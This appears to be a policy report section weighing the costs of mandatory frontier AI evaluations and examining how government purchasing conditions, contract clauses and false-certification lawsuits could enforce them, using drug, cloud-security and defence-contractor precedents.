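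## What does an evaluation mandate cost?

The tests cost little compared with developing the models. A mandate's larger drawbacks are indirect. People wait longer for useful models, small companies may struggle with the process, foreign developers may avoid a country that requires tests, and users may trust a model too much because it passed.

### The price of the tests

Standard tests are cheap to run. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks of skills such as coding and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each.

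A serious search for dangerous capabilities costs far more, mainly because it takes experts' time. In the earlier example of a government testing office, 45 specialists evaluated 30 models a year for $22.5m. That is $750,000 per model, or a year and a half of one specialist's work. An evaluation at that price adds 0.15% to the cost of a model that took $500m to develop, and an evaluation ten times as expensive would add only 1.5%.

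Compliance costs are a larger share of the value of cheaper products. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the rules for high-risk uses would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth about €170,000, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is between 5% and 9% of the system's value, but the Commission made these estimates years before any company had to comply.

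Governments currently spend very little on testing. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, compared the £80m a year that the UK's AISI receives with the more than £2tn a year that the world spends on AI. AISI's budget is 0.004% of that total.

### New drugs after 1962

American drug regulation provides the best-known evidence that required tests can have large indirect costs. Before 1962, a company had to show that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had a limited time to object. Amendments passed that year also required proof that the drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over how companies ran their trials. Much of the political pressure came from thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects in Europe, although the FDA had kept it off the American market under the old law.

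Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted drugs with a new chemical formula. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the 1962 amendments, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the years before them, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 a year for the later period, and Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall of 25 a year to the amendments.

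Losing 25 drugs a year would do little harm if they didn't work. Peltzman therefore checked evaluations by the American Medical Association. Of the drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962, 20% were of doubtful effectiveness or no better than a cheaper drug, compared with about 10% of those introduced from 1964 to 1970. The improvement was only marginally significant, and most of the earlier drugs had been effective too. Peltzman's estimates for 1970 were roughly as follows:

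| Effect of the amendments | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Benefits lost because companies introduced fewer drugs | $300m to $400m |
| Higher prices because of weaker competition | $50m |
| Money saved on ineffective drugs | Less than half of $100m to $150m |
| Extra spending by the FDA | $7m to $15m |

Overall, the amendments harmed consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases would have. Very little of that harm came from the expense of running the system.

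Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, object that Peltzman blamed the amendments for everything his model could not explain. They argue that scientists might already have made the easier discoveries, and that thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious even without the amendments. Advances in science would also have led companies to run more expensive safety tests anyway.

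Grabowski and colleagues propose comparing the United States with Britain, which had a similar drug industry but different regulation. Peltzman had already made a simple comparison of this kind. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. A shortage of discoveries or a general fear of new drugs should have affected Britain as well, so the 54% fall in this ratio suggests that American regulation caused a good part of the American decline. However, the comparison covers only two countries.

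Later reforms reduced some of the delay. A 1992 law had drug companies pay fees to the FDA and required the agency to meet performance goals. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) cites research that found large benefits for consumers with little loss of safety. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline had more safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the result.

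Fees alone may not speed up reviews. A 2012 law introduced them for generic drugs, but the median approval time rose from 32 to 42 months by 2015. The FDA was already supposed to decide within 180 days, but missing that deadline had no consequences.

### Four weeks is a long time for an AI model

Four weeks of AI testing seems trivial compared with the time drug approval now takes. The average time to approval rose from seven months before the 1962 amendments to 8.9 years in 1990–96, according to figures from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development. The true increase was smaller, because the earlier figure covers only the FDA's review and the later one includes clinical trials.

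But AI models become obsolete much faster than drugs. If a developer releases a new model every two months, the 20 business days that the EU's Code recommends for outside evaluators would take up nearly half the time before the next release. For a drug, a wait of 8.9 years takes up about the same share of a 20-year patent. According to SmarterX, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argues that developers recover the cost of training a frontier model in its first few months on general sale. If he is right, each week of delay could be expensive.

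The delay is less harmful than this comparison suggests. Evaluators can work while the developer prepares for launch, and the developer can keep selling its previous model. If customers choose a rival, the developer may lose a month of sales, but the rival gains and the customers still get a useful model. Society mainly loses the benefit the new model would have offered over the best one already available.

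A delay before public release also doesn't accumulate if the developer can build its next model in the meantime. Customers get each model four weeks late, but models improve at the same rate. By contrast, one estimate cited by Grabowski and colleagues put the cost of developing a new drug at $1.2m in 1962 and $11.5m in 1972. Companies will develop fewer products if each becomes ten times as expensive to develop, but an evaluation that adds 0.15% to a model's cost should have no such effect.

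When a mandate covers internal deployment, the delays add up, because developers use each model to help build the next. Suppose each generation takes four months to build with the help of the previous one, so twelve generations take four years. If the developer must wait a month before using each generation, the same twelve take five years.

### Small companies

A required evaluation can cost the first company to undergo it more than it costs later ones. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied FDA approvals of high-risk medical devices. The first company to seek approval for a new kind of device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than companies that followed with similar devices. Stern estimated that a delay of this length would add at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market. Small companies were less likely to go first, which would make sense if they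 were less able to afford the delay.

Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but they fell after the FDA published objective guidelines. Much of the delay therefore seems to have come from uncertainty about what the FDA wanted. An AI regulator could reduce similar uncertainty by publishing its procedures, thresholds and required documents early, while keeping the test questions secret.

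In frontier AI, the first company to reach a new dangerous capability will usually be a large one that can afford to wait while evaluators design a test. A small penalty for going first might be useful if it made developers less eager to race. By contrast, patients clearly lose when the first company to develop a new heart valve gives up.

Most proposals use thresholds to exempt small developers. The thresholds in California's law and the July FRONTIER Act depend partly on a developer's revenue, but the EU's depends only on computing power. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140m and 10²⁵ cost about $14m. A $750,000 evaluation would add 0.5% to the first bill and 5% to the second. The EU's rules could therefore noticeably burden a well-funded start-up, but they probably wouldn't put it out of business.

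These thresholds don't help start-ups that adapt a frontier model for a regulated use. A company with ten employees that sells a diagnostic tool needs medical approval whatever its revenue. Stern's findings apply most directly to such companies, since many of them make medical devices. A size threshold also exempts small developers whose models are dangerous, so each exemption saves money but somewhat reduces safety.

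### Could Britain lose access to the best models?

On 6 December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent testing of frontier models before release. Metreweli had argued for such testing a day earlier, comparing it with safety checks in aviation and medicine. Reynolds feared a situation in which Britain legislated and, "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also said it was not as easy as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away, Business Secretary says*).

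The argument rests on Britain's weak bargaining position. Frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, so Britain could enforce a mandate only by blocking foreign models. British companies use those models through subscriptions and cloud services, and they need them to find weaknesses in their software before attackers do. A ban could therefore hurt Britain more than the developer.

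British officials also fear that AISI could lose early access to models if a new regulator is created, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin. Sandle reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others give AISI models before release under voluntary agreements. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should not become a regulator itself, because that would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. A developer may share awkward details with researchers that it would withhold from a regulator that could fine it.

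The best evidence on lost access comes from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Developers delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Developers do sometimes keep models out of places with burdensome rules, so Reynolds's concern is reasonable.

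But most of these cases involved data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of them. Britain never waited for the highest-ranked model of the time, and the EU waited only once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus. In the first five months of 2026, developers did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market.

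The GovAI data end before August 2026, when the EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models. Counting delays after that date would test Reynolds's argument much better. The EU is also a larger market than Britain, so a developer that accepts European rules might still decide that British ones were not worth complying with.

The US government may pose a greater threat to British access. Its June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off British users although no British law was involved. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes companies and governments increasingly restricting models on security grounds. Britain cannot prevent such restrictions by declining to regulate.

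The British government seems to want the power to demand tests in some cases without imposing a general duty. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece that opposes the idea, describes an amendment the government proposed to a cybersecurity bill in October. The amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies and require developers to test their models, including foreign developers whose models are used by British energy companies or data centres.

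Liam Byrne, who chairs Parliament's Business and Trade Committee, argues that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Developers' response would probably depend on how much extra work a British test required. If Britain accepted a good evaluation already done for the EU or the United States, a developer would have almost no reason to stay away. If it required a separate month of tests, some developers would probably launch in Britain a month late.

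The British government prefers an international agreement and plans to seek one, called the Manchester Compact, during its G20 presidency in 2027. A shared test would remove the risk that a country loses access by acting alone, but negotiations may take years.

Developers are less likely to respond by moving abroad, because rules on sales apply wherever a developer is based. Rules on internal use are easier to escape, because a developer could move its research to a country without them, though it would have to move staff and find enough computing power.

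### The race with China

Opponents of an American mandate often argue that it would help China. Advanced AI could bring military and economic power, and Chinese developers are trying to catch up and would use any time that American developers spent waiting for evaluators. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the Trump administration's earlier approach as rapid innovation without guardrails to beat China. The voluntary testing agreements the administration signed in May 2026 were a sharp change from that approach.

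The argument is weak when applied to a short test before public release. The developer can keep training its next model and using the current one internally, so its research loses little time. Waiting might protect a lead, since foreign competitors cannot study a model they cannot use. China also tests chatbots before launch, and its developers have remained competitive.

China's rules exempt internal models, however, so its example does not show that every kind of testing is manageable. An American mandate on internal use, unlike China's rules, could slow AI research because the delays would add up from one model to the next. The argument from competition is much stronger against a mandate on internal use, but models that help build their successors are among those that safety researchers most want to test.

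Customers may also turn to untested models. Mulligan argues that people used potentially unsafe remedies outside the FDA's control while they waited for Covid-19 vaccines, and that a full account of the cost of delay should include the use of those remedies. An AI customer who cannot get a new American model might download a Chinese one. This seems unlikely if the wait is four weeks and the previous American model is still on sale, but more likely if the wait is a year.

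### When people trust a pass too much

An evaluation can make a model's users less careful. A hospital may skip its own checks because a model has passed a government evaluation, even if that evaluation covered only biological weapons. The American Bazaar asks what officials can meaningfully test in 30 days, given the almost limitless ways people use a frontier model.

Suppose again that 5 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that customers' own checks catch 75% of the dangerous ones. Without a mandate, an average of 1.25 dangerous models get through. If a required test catches 80% of dangerous models, including 80% of those that customers miss, only 0.25 get through as long as customers keep checking. If they stop, one gets through, and most of the benefit disappears. A mandate lets more dangerous models through if it replaces checks that were better than the test. For example, if the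 test catches only 60% and customers stop checking, two get through, compared with 1.25 without the mandate.

There is little direct evidence on how customers react when an AI system passes a test. Doctors prescribed the painkiller Vioxx widely after the FDA approved it, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes how unsettling such recalls were for patients. But Vioxx does not show that approval made people careless overall, since without the FDA they might have taken even more dangerous drugs.

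The evidence from road safety is better. Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers protected by seat belts and other required devices drove less carefully, which cancelled the benefit. But Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, found that the laws reduced deaths with no significant sign of riskier driving, so people do not always respond to protection by taking more risks.

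A regulator can limit false assurance by stating which version of a model passed, which dangers the evaluators tested for and which they didn't. It can also require hospitals and other users in sensitive settings to keep running their own checks. Developers already tell customers that their models are safe, so some customers are probably too trusting even without a mandate.

### Weighing delay against disaster

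A regulator could compare the expected harm that a test prevents with the cost of the test and the delay. Let *p* be the chance that an untested model causes a disaster, *r* the share of such disasters that testing prevents, and *H* the harm. Let *B* be the benefit that society loses in each month without the new model, *t* the delay in months, and *T* the cost of the test. Testing is worthwhile if

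*p × r × H > B × t + T*

Suppose a disaster would do $1 trillion of harm and testing would prevent half of such disasters. The test costs $1m and delays the model by a month, which costs society $1 billion. The answer then depends almost entirely on *p* (all figures are invented):

| Chance of disaster without the test | Expected harm prevented | Cost of test and delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $5bn | $1bn |
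| 1 in 500 | $1bn | $1bn |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50m | $1bn |
| 1 in 1 million | $0.5m | $1bn |

For common failures, such as wrong answers about cancelled flights, a regulator can count cases and estimate *p* fairly well. Nobody can do this for a disaster that has never happened. One expert may think the chance is 1 in 100 and another 1 in 10,000, and no existing evaluation can show which is right. They would therefore disagree about whether the test is worth its cost, even if they agreed about everything else.

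The drug debate had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Peltzman wrote that his main method was inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs. His larger study treated them separately, and Reason (1973) reports that it weighed two years of extra testing against the benefit of preventing a disaster like thalidomide. Peltzman concluded that including these drugs made the amendments look worse, because the same rules also delay unusually good drugs. But doctors can stop prescribing a harmful drug, while nobody could recall an engineered virus or a copied set of model weights. The worst AI disasters could be much larger than thalidomide as a result, so Peltzman's conclusion may not apply to them.

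Delay can also cause rare but very large harms. Mulligan estimates that approving Covid-19 vaccines faster in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits for health and the economy. A new AI model might help scientists design a vaccine during a pandemic, or help engineers repair widely used software before criminals attack it. A regulator that counts small chances of disaster from releasing a model should also count those from withholding it.

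Some of the disagreement is about values. As the political scientist David Seidman wrote about drugs, nobody knows the risks or the benefits precisely, and both depend on values that people may not share. Some people would accept a sure loss of $1 billion to avoid a tiny chance of a catastrophe, even if the expected harm was less than $1 billion.

A regulator can make the decision depend less on *p* by reducing the average delay. Suppose it screens every model for one week and tests only the suspicious ones for another three. If the screening catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, as in the earlier example, about 13.5 of every 100 models need the longer test. The total delay for those 100 models falls from 400 weeks to about 140. The screening would miss some dangerous models, so testing might prevent 40% of disasters instead of 50%. Even so, testing would be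 worthwhile if the chance of disaster were at least about 1 in 1,100, instead of 1 in 500.

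## How do purchasing requirements work, and how are they enforced?

A government can often set conditions on what it buys without a new law. President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, for example, sets up a voluntary review and expressly avoids creating a licence. But Tillipman (2026) points out in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the leading developers already sell to the federal government and want to sell more. Officials could therefore make the review a condition of government business, and developers would probably argue about the terms and then accept them.

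### Statute, executive policy or a single purchase

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, describes three ways in which a safety evaluation could become a condition of sale.

Congress can set by statute what agencies may buy. Passing a statute is slow, but the statute binds every agency it names and stays in force when the president changes.

The president can also set purchasing requirements by executive order. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, writes a memo on how to carry out the order. Officials then change the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchases, or issue a "deviation", which lets an agency depart from the rulebook immediately. The Department of Energy has already used this process to turn an order about "unbiased AI" into a contract clause. The next president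 can undo such a policy as quickly as it was made.

An agency can also act alone, without any change in policy. It can make participation in an evaluation programme one of the criteria for a single purchase, or consider it when deciding whether a bidder is responsible enough to do the work. But other agencies need not follow, and outsiders would have to read thousands of calls for bids to find out what the government was demanding.

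American law limits what an agency can demand on its own authority, because a condition that restricts competition must reflect the agency's needs or have a basis in law. A veterans' hospital can easily justify a test for medical errors. An office that buys software to summarise letters would find it harder to show that it needs a model tested for help with biological weapons, since its staff are unlikely to ask for such help. A statute requiring the test would remove this difficulty. Individual agencies are therefore well placed to require tests for their own setting, but Congress or the White House would probably have to require tests for dangers that are the same in every product.

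### An imagined purchase

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits wants a language model to summarise claimants' files, and expects to spend about $20m over three years. The purchase might go as follows:

1. Officials decide what a good summary contains and which mistakes could cost a claimant money. They also decide whether the underlying model must have passed an evaluation for wider dangers.
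2. They publish a call for bids with the conditions, the scoring method and the terms of the contract.
3. Three software companies bid. None of them makes its own model, so each asks a developer for evidence, such as an outside evaluator's report on the exact version it will use.
4. Officials reject any bid that fails a condition and score the others.
5. They choose a winner, check that it can do the work and sign the contract. A losing bidder may challenge the decision.
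6. The agency tries the finished product on old files before staff use it on live claims.
7. Whenever the developer replaces the model, the agency repeats its tests. It can stop using the product if the new version does badly.

At step 4, the agency gives up to 60 points for quality and up to 40 for price. The cheapest bid gets all 40 price points, and a bid that costs twice as much gets 20. The bids are as follows (all figures are invented):

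| Bidder | Price | Price points | Quality points | Total | Has the model passed the evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20m | 32 | 54 | 86 | Yes |
| B | $16m | 40 | 50 | 90 | No |
| C | $25m | 25.6 | 55 | 80.6 | Yes |

Bidder B wins if the agency ignores the evaluation. If evaluated models get three extra points, A rises to 89 and B still wins. If they get ten, A wins by 96 to 90. But B could win the contract back by cutting its price below $13m, because lowering the cheapest bid also reduces A's price points. With a ten-point advantage, the missing evaluation would therefore cost B a little over $3m.

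If the evaluation is an eligibility condition, B cannot win at any price, so A wins and the agency pays $4m more than B bid. American agencies usually rate bids with words such as "outstanding" and "acceptable" instead of points, but they make the same trade-off.

An eligibility condition gives developers a stronger reason to get their models evaluated than a scoring advantage does, but it works only if enough bidders can meet it. If nobody can, the agency has to drop the condition or go without the product. Tillipman thinks a scoring advantage is often more powerful at first, because companies change their behaviour before anyone announces a mandate, and the advantage can later become a condition. An agency could offer extra points now and set a date when the evaluation becomes compulsory. This would give developers time to prepare and reward those who get evaluated early.

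### How a condition reaches a developer that sells nothing to the state

In the imagined purchase, the developer never signs a contract with the agency. A flow-down clause can still apply to the developer, because the software company has to pass the terms to its cloud provider, which passes them to the developer. The Department of Energy's clause, for instance, applies to subcontractors at every level.

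Main contractors may pass the terms on to other companies even if nobody requires them to. A main contractor can be sued if it certifies something false, so it wants written promises from the companies that know the facts. Tillipman expects contractors to pass on duties such as reporting incidents and cooperating with audits, including through the standard terms on which developers give other companies access to their models.

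This depends on bargaining power, which a small software company lacks with a developer that has billions in revenue. The company can threaten to switch models, but it may have built its product around the developer's. If the developer refuses, the agency loses a bidder and the developer loses a small customer. A flow-down is more likely to succeed when many contractors need the same term at the same time, which is a reason to put the term in a government-wide clause.

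### Accessibility, 1998 to 2023

Three earlier American purchasing requirements show how well such rules work. The oldest is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which Congress strengthened in 1998. Since June 2001, it has required federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. For example, a website's buttons must have labels that a screen-reading program can find.

Suppliers usually document a product's accessibility by filling in a standard form on how well it meets each requirement. Tillipman says the form became a credential far beyond the government. Other large buyers began to ask for it, and many suppliers found it cheaper to build one accessible product than to keep a separate version for the government.

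The results inside the government are much less impressive. In a 2023 assessment, agencies reported that fewer than 30% of their most-viewed web pages, documents and videos fully met the standard, more than twenty years after it took effect. Agencies made many of those pages themselves, so the figure doesn't directly measure what suppliers sold, but it suggests that agencies did not check very carefully. Suppliers attest to their own compliance on the form, and a disabled person who cannot use a product has a legal complaint against the agency, not the supplier. Section 508 is therefore good evidence that a purchasing rule can spread through a market even when no one verifies that products comply.

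### Cloud services, 2011 to 2022

OMB created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) with a memo in December 2011 because every agency was separately reviewing the security of the same cloud services. Under FedRAMP, a cloud company hires an accredited outside assessor to test its security against a common standard. An agency reviews the results and authorises the service, and other agencies can reuse the assessment and review.

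A cloud company that wanted federal customers soon had little choice but to take part in FedRAMP. The Government Accountability Office found that authorisations at 24 large agencies rose from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019. But 15 of the 24 agencies said they did not always use the programme. One was using 90 services without FedRAMP authorisation, and the other 14 were using a total of 157. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2022, eleven years after the memo.

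Few agencies could test a frontier model themselves, and FedRAMP is the closest precedent for a central AI evaluation they could use instead. It shares a weakness with Gujarat's old pollution audits, in that the company chooses and pays its assessor. It also covers the security of the service, not the behaviour of the model, so a chatbot with the strictest authorisation could still help someone plan a cyberattack.

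### Defence contractors, 2017 to 2026

The Defense Department first relied on contractors' own statements that they met its requirements, then decided to use outside assessors, and in July 2026 paused most of that plan.

From the end of 2017, contractors that held sensitive but unclassified military information had to meet 110 security requirements. They attested to their own compliance, and nobody routinely checked. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general examined ten contractors and found that they did not consistently meet the requirements, with failures as basic as weak passwords. Self-attestation also let careless contractors underbid careful ones, who had to include the cost of security in their prices.

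The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which an outside assessor would certify many contractors before they could win work. Contractors complained about the cost, and in 2021 the department narrowed the plan to let more of them assess themselves. The rule setting up the programme took effect only on 16 December 2024, according to DoD (2025). Self-assessments became a condition of some contracts in November 2025, and outside assessments were due to follow a year later.

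The Pentagon suspended the second phase of its CMMC cybersecurity requirements on 13 July 2026, four months before it was to begin. *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (SC Media, 2026) reports that government research suggested the phase would drive many businesses out of defence work, and puts the cost to small businesses at more than $7 billion. In *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026), experts said the programme also needed thousands of assessors but had about 100. The department had estimated that some 76,600 contractors would eventually need outside certification every three years. With 100 assessors, each would have had to certify about 255 contractors a year.

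The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, still lets its buying offices require self-assessments. Contractors must still meet the underlying security requirements, and SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the government will carry out some evaluations itself. Over half of the more than 1,100 responses to the department's review supported the pause, which is unsurprising because most came from the companies that would have had to pay. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force outlined short- and medium-term changes in October.

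Nothing in this history suggests that self-attestation had started to work. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two industry surveys from August 2026 in which contractors were more confident than their evidence justified. Self-attestation prevailed over outside checks because there were too few people to do the checks and too many small companies that would have had to pay for them.

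In frontier AI, a condition on the underlying model would apply directly to only perhaps five or ten developers, all of them large, so neither the cost nor the number of evaluators would have to grow with the number of contractors. If the condition applied to every company that builds a product on those models, however, the government would soon face the same shortage of evaluators. This is a strong reason to evaluate each model once, centrally, and keep the tests of individual products short.

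The suspension also gave companies a reason to wait before preparing for later rules. Contractors that paid for an early certification got less than they expected, while those that waited saved their money. A developer may remember this when deciding whether to prepare for an AI purchasing condition.

### The federal rules in December 2026

In early December 2026, no government-wide rule required a developer to pass a safety evaluation before an agency could buy its model, though several rules came close to requiring this.

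OMB issued two memos in April 2025, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. The memo on use covers "high-impact" AI, which mainly means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, write an assessment of its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. If the supplier won't let them see inside the model, they can test it by giving it questions and studying its answers. An agency must either stop using a system that does not comply or grant a waiver. The benefits agency's tool might well be covered, if officials mostly relied on its summaries to decide claims. But these duties apply to the agency's own use of the system, so they put little pressure on the model's developer.

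The purchasing memo applies to calls for bids issued from about October 2025 onward. Under the memo, agencies should prefer American AI and write contracts that let them monitor a system's performance and risks.

The most detailed contract terms are in a clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing office. GSA published a first draft in March 2026 and a second in June. The final version took effect on 19 October as a deviation, and a formal rule is to follow. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is an important feature and the model handles government data. It does not cover AI that a contractor uses only internally. GSA planned to add the clause to its largest standing contract in November.

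The clause contains five terms that bear on testing:

- The government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of its choice.
- It may run its own benchmarks on the product as its staff actually use it, and the contractor must make its best efforts to provide the tools.
- Before replacing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new version alongside the old one. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, gives the minimum periods as 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
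- The contractor must report a material change that weakens the model's safeguards or truthfulness within seven days of identifying it. The report has to describe how the contractor evaluated the change and what harm it found.
- The government may suspend use of the model at any time.

Running benchmarks on the live product is a good way for an agency to check that it got the version it was promised. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* describes an earlier draft of the clause that would have let the government keep its benchmarks secret, which makes it harder for a supplier to fit its model to the test.

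But all of this happens after the government has bought the product. The clause does not make an evaluation a condition of winning the contract, set a pass mark or require an outside evaluator. The government may test the product but does not have to. The seven-day deadline starts only when the contractor identifies a problem, so a contractor that tests less has less to report. If another company controls when a model is retired, Zava notes, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and use its best efforts to get access to the successor.

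A purchasing condition can easily fail to reach the developer, as the clause's flow-down to subcontractors shows. The June draft tied duties to a company's role in building or running the AI. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the final version covers subcontractors only if they handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this limit on the grounds that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The limit is sensible in a clause meant mainly to protect data, but it would be a poor model for a safety condition, because a developer that lets a cloud company run its model and never sees government data may have no obligations to the government.

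*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that suppliers and civil-liberties groups mostly welcomed the final text as an improvement on the drafts, though an association of technology companies still thought parts of it could keep firms out of the public market.

A March 2026 agreement between GSA and CAISI could supply the missing evaluation. Under it, CAISI supports evaluations for USAi, the GSA platform where agencies try out and adopt AI models. A buyer could then ask CAISI about a model instead of testing it from scratch, much as agencies reuse FedRAMP authorisations. Tillipman expects a CAISI assessment to influence buyers even if no call for bids mentions it. But the agreement does not require any agency to buy only assessed models. And according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman cites, administration officials told CAISI a week after the June order to stop publishing its assessments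 while they carried out the order. That would make an assessment less valuable to the developer, because other buyers could not see it.

The defence authorisation act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, orders the Defense Department to write security standards for military AI and put them into contracts with companies that develop or host AI for the department. The standards are to cover dangers such as stolen model weights, poisoned training data and tampering, and to build on existing frameworks such as CMMC. The act also sets up a team to design a method for assessing the models the department uses. The security standards protect models from attackers but do not test what the models themselves might do. Better protection against theft still matters for safety, because a thief can remove a model's safeguards.

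In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed going further by making safety review a condition of federal contracts. Models would be checked before the sale instead of after it, and a developer that refused would lose every federal customer at once. The proposal raises some of the same questions as a mandate, such as who does the review, which version they test and what happens to a contract when the developer updates the model. But it would avoid one of a mandate's worst effects, because a developer whose safe model wrongly failed the review could still sell it to non-federal customers.

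### Model clauses in Europe and testing in Canada

The EU offers public buyers ready-made contract terms for AI. A group of procurement specialists working with the European Commission published the current version in March 2025, building on clauses that the city of Amsterdam first wrote in 2018. The full version, for high-risk systems, requires the supplier to manage the system's risks, test it before delivery, keep records and let the buyer audit it. A lighter version covers other systems. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses start only in December 2027, so a city that adopts the clauses now can impose these requirements by contract a year before the law does.

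The clauses are voluntary, and they deal with finished systems more than with the general-purpose models they are built on. EU procurement law also requires a buyer's conditions to relate to the purchase. A city could demand tests of the chatbot it wants, but it could not normally require the developer to spend a certain share of its budget on safety research, since that is general company policy. A European purchasing requirement therefore has to influence research through the tests a product must pass.

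Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which dates from 2019, requires federal departments to rate a system's possible impact on a four-level scale before they use it. They must test the system before it goes live and, at every level but the lowest, have at least one qualified expert review it. For commercial software, the government also keeps the right to access and test each released version if an audit or investigation requires it. Like OMB's memo, the directive binds departments directly and suppliers only through their contracts. But suppliers can tell early from the scale how much evidence a buyer will need, and departments publish their ratings.

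### Ending a contract and excluding a supplier

When a supplier breaks the terms, the simplest remedy is to stop using the product and end the contract. The US government can end most contracts at any time if it pays for the work already done. Ending one for cause is harsher, because the supplier may have to pay some of the government's costs and the failure counts against it in later bids. GSA's clause caps what the supplier owes for removing the AI at 25% of the affected order. On a $20m order, that is up to $5m, five times California's maximum fine for a violation by a developer.

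A government can also exclude a company from all federal contracts, usually for up to three years, which could cost a developer far more than losing one contract. The threat is less convincing when only a few companies make frontier models, because an agency that depends on one of them would suffer too. Officials are supposed to use this power to protect the government, not to punish companies, but they could abuse it. In 2026 a contract dispute with Anthropic led to a government-wide order to stop using the company's technology, but a court temporarily blocked the order.

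### Suing over a false certificate

A false statement about compliance can cost a company much more than the breach itself. Under the False Claims Act, a company that makes a false claim for government money, either knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. The Act also covers anyone who causes another company to make a false claim, so a developer that gave a software company a fake test report could be liable even if it never dealt with the government. A whistleblower can bring the case and normally keeps between 15% and 30% of the money recovered.

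In January 2021, for example, the defence contractor MORSECORP reported to the Defense Department that its cybersecurity scored 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the true score was −142. The company did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. It had also used an outside email host without making sure that it met FedRAMP's security standard. In March 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6m, of which a whistleblower received $851,000.

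A reward of that size gives employees a good reason to report a faked test, and California's AI law offers nothing similar. Still, the false score stood for 29 months, and the government might never have learned of it without the whistleblower. Lawsuits are therefore a useful addition to outside checks but a weak replacement for them.

The rules on what counts as false also matter for how a government words its conditions. A false statement must concern something important enough to affect payment, which is why the Department of Energy's policy describes compliance with its AI principles as "material". The statement must also be specific enough to be proved false. "We ran this test on this version, and it failed 3 times in 500" is either true or false, whereas "We used reasonable efforts to make the model safe" is very hard to disprove. JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in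 Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’* explains that defence contractors must affirm their compliance every year, even at CMMC's lowest level. An AI contract could require a new signed statement with each new version of the model.

### Protests and waivers

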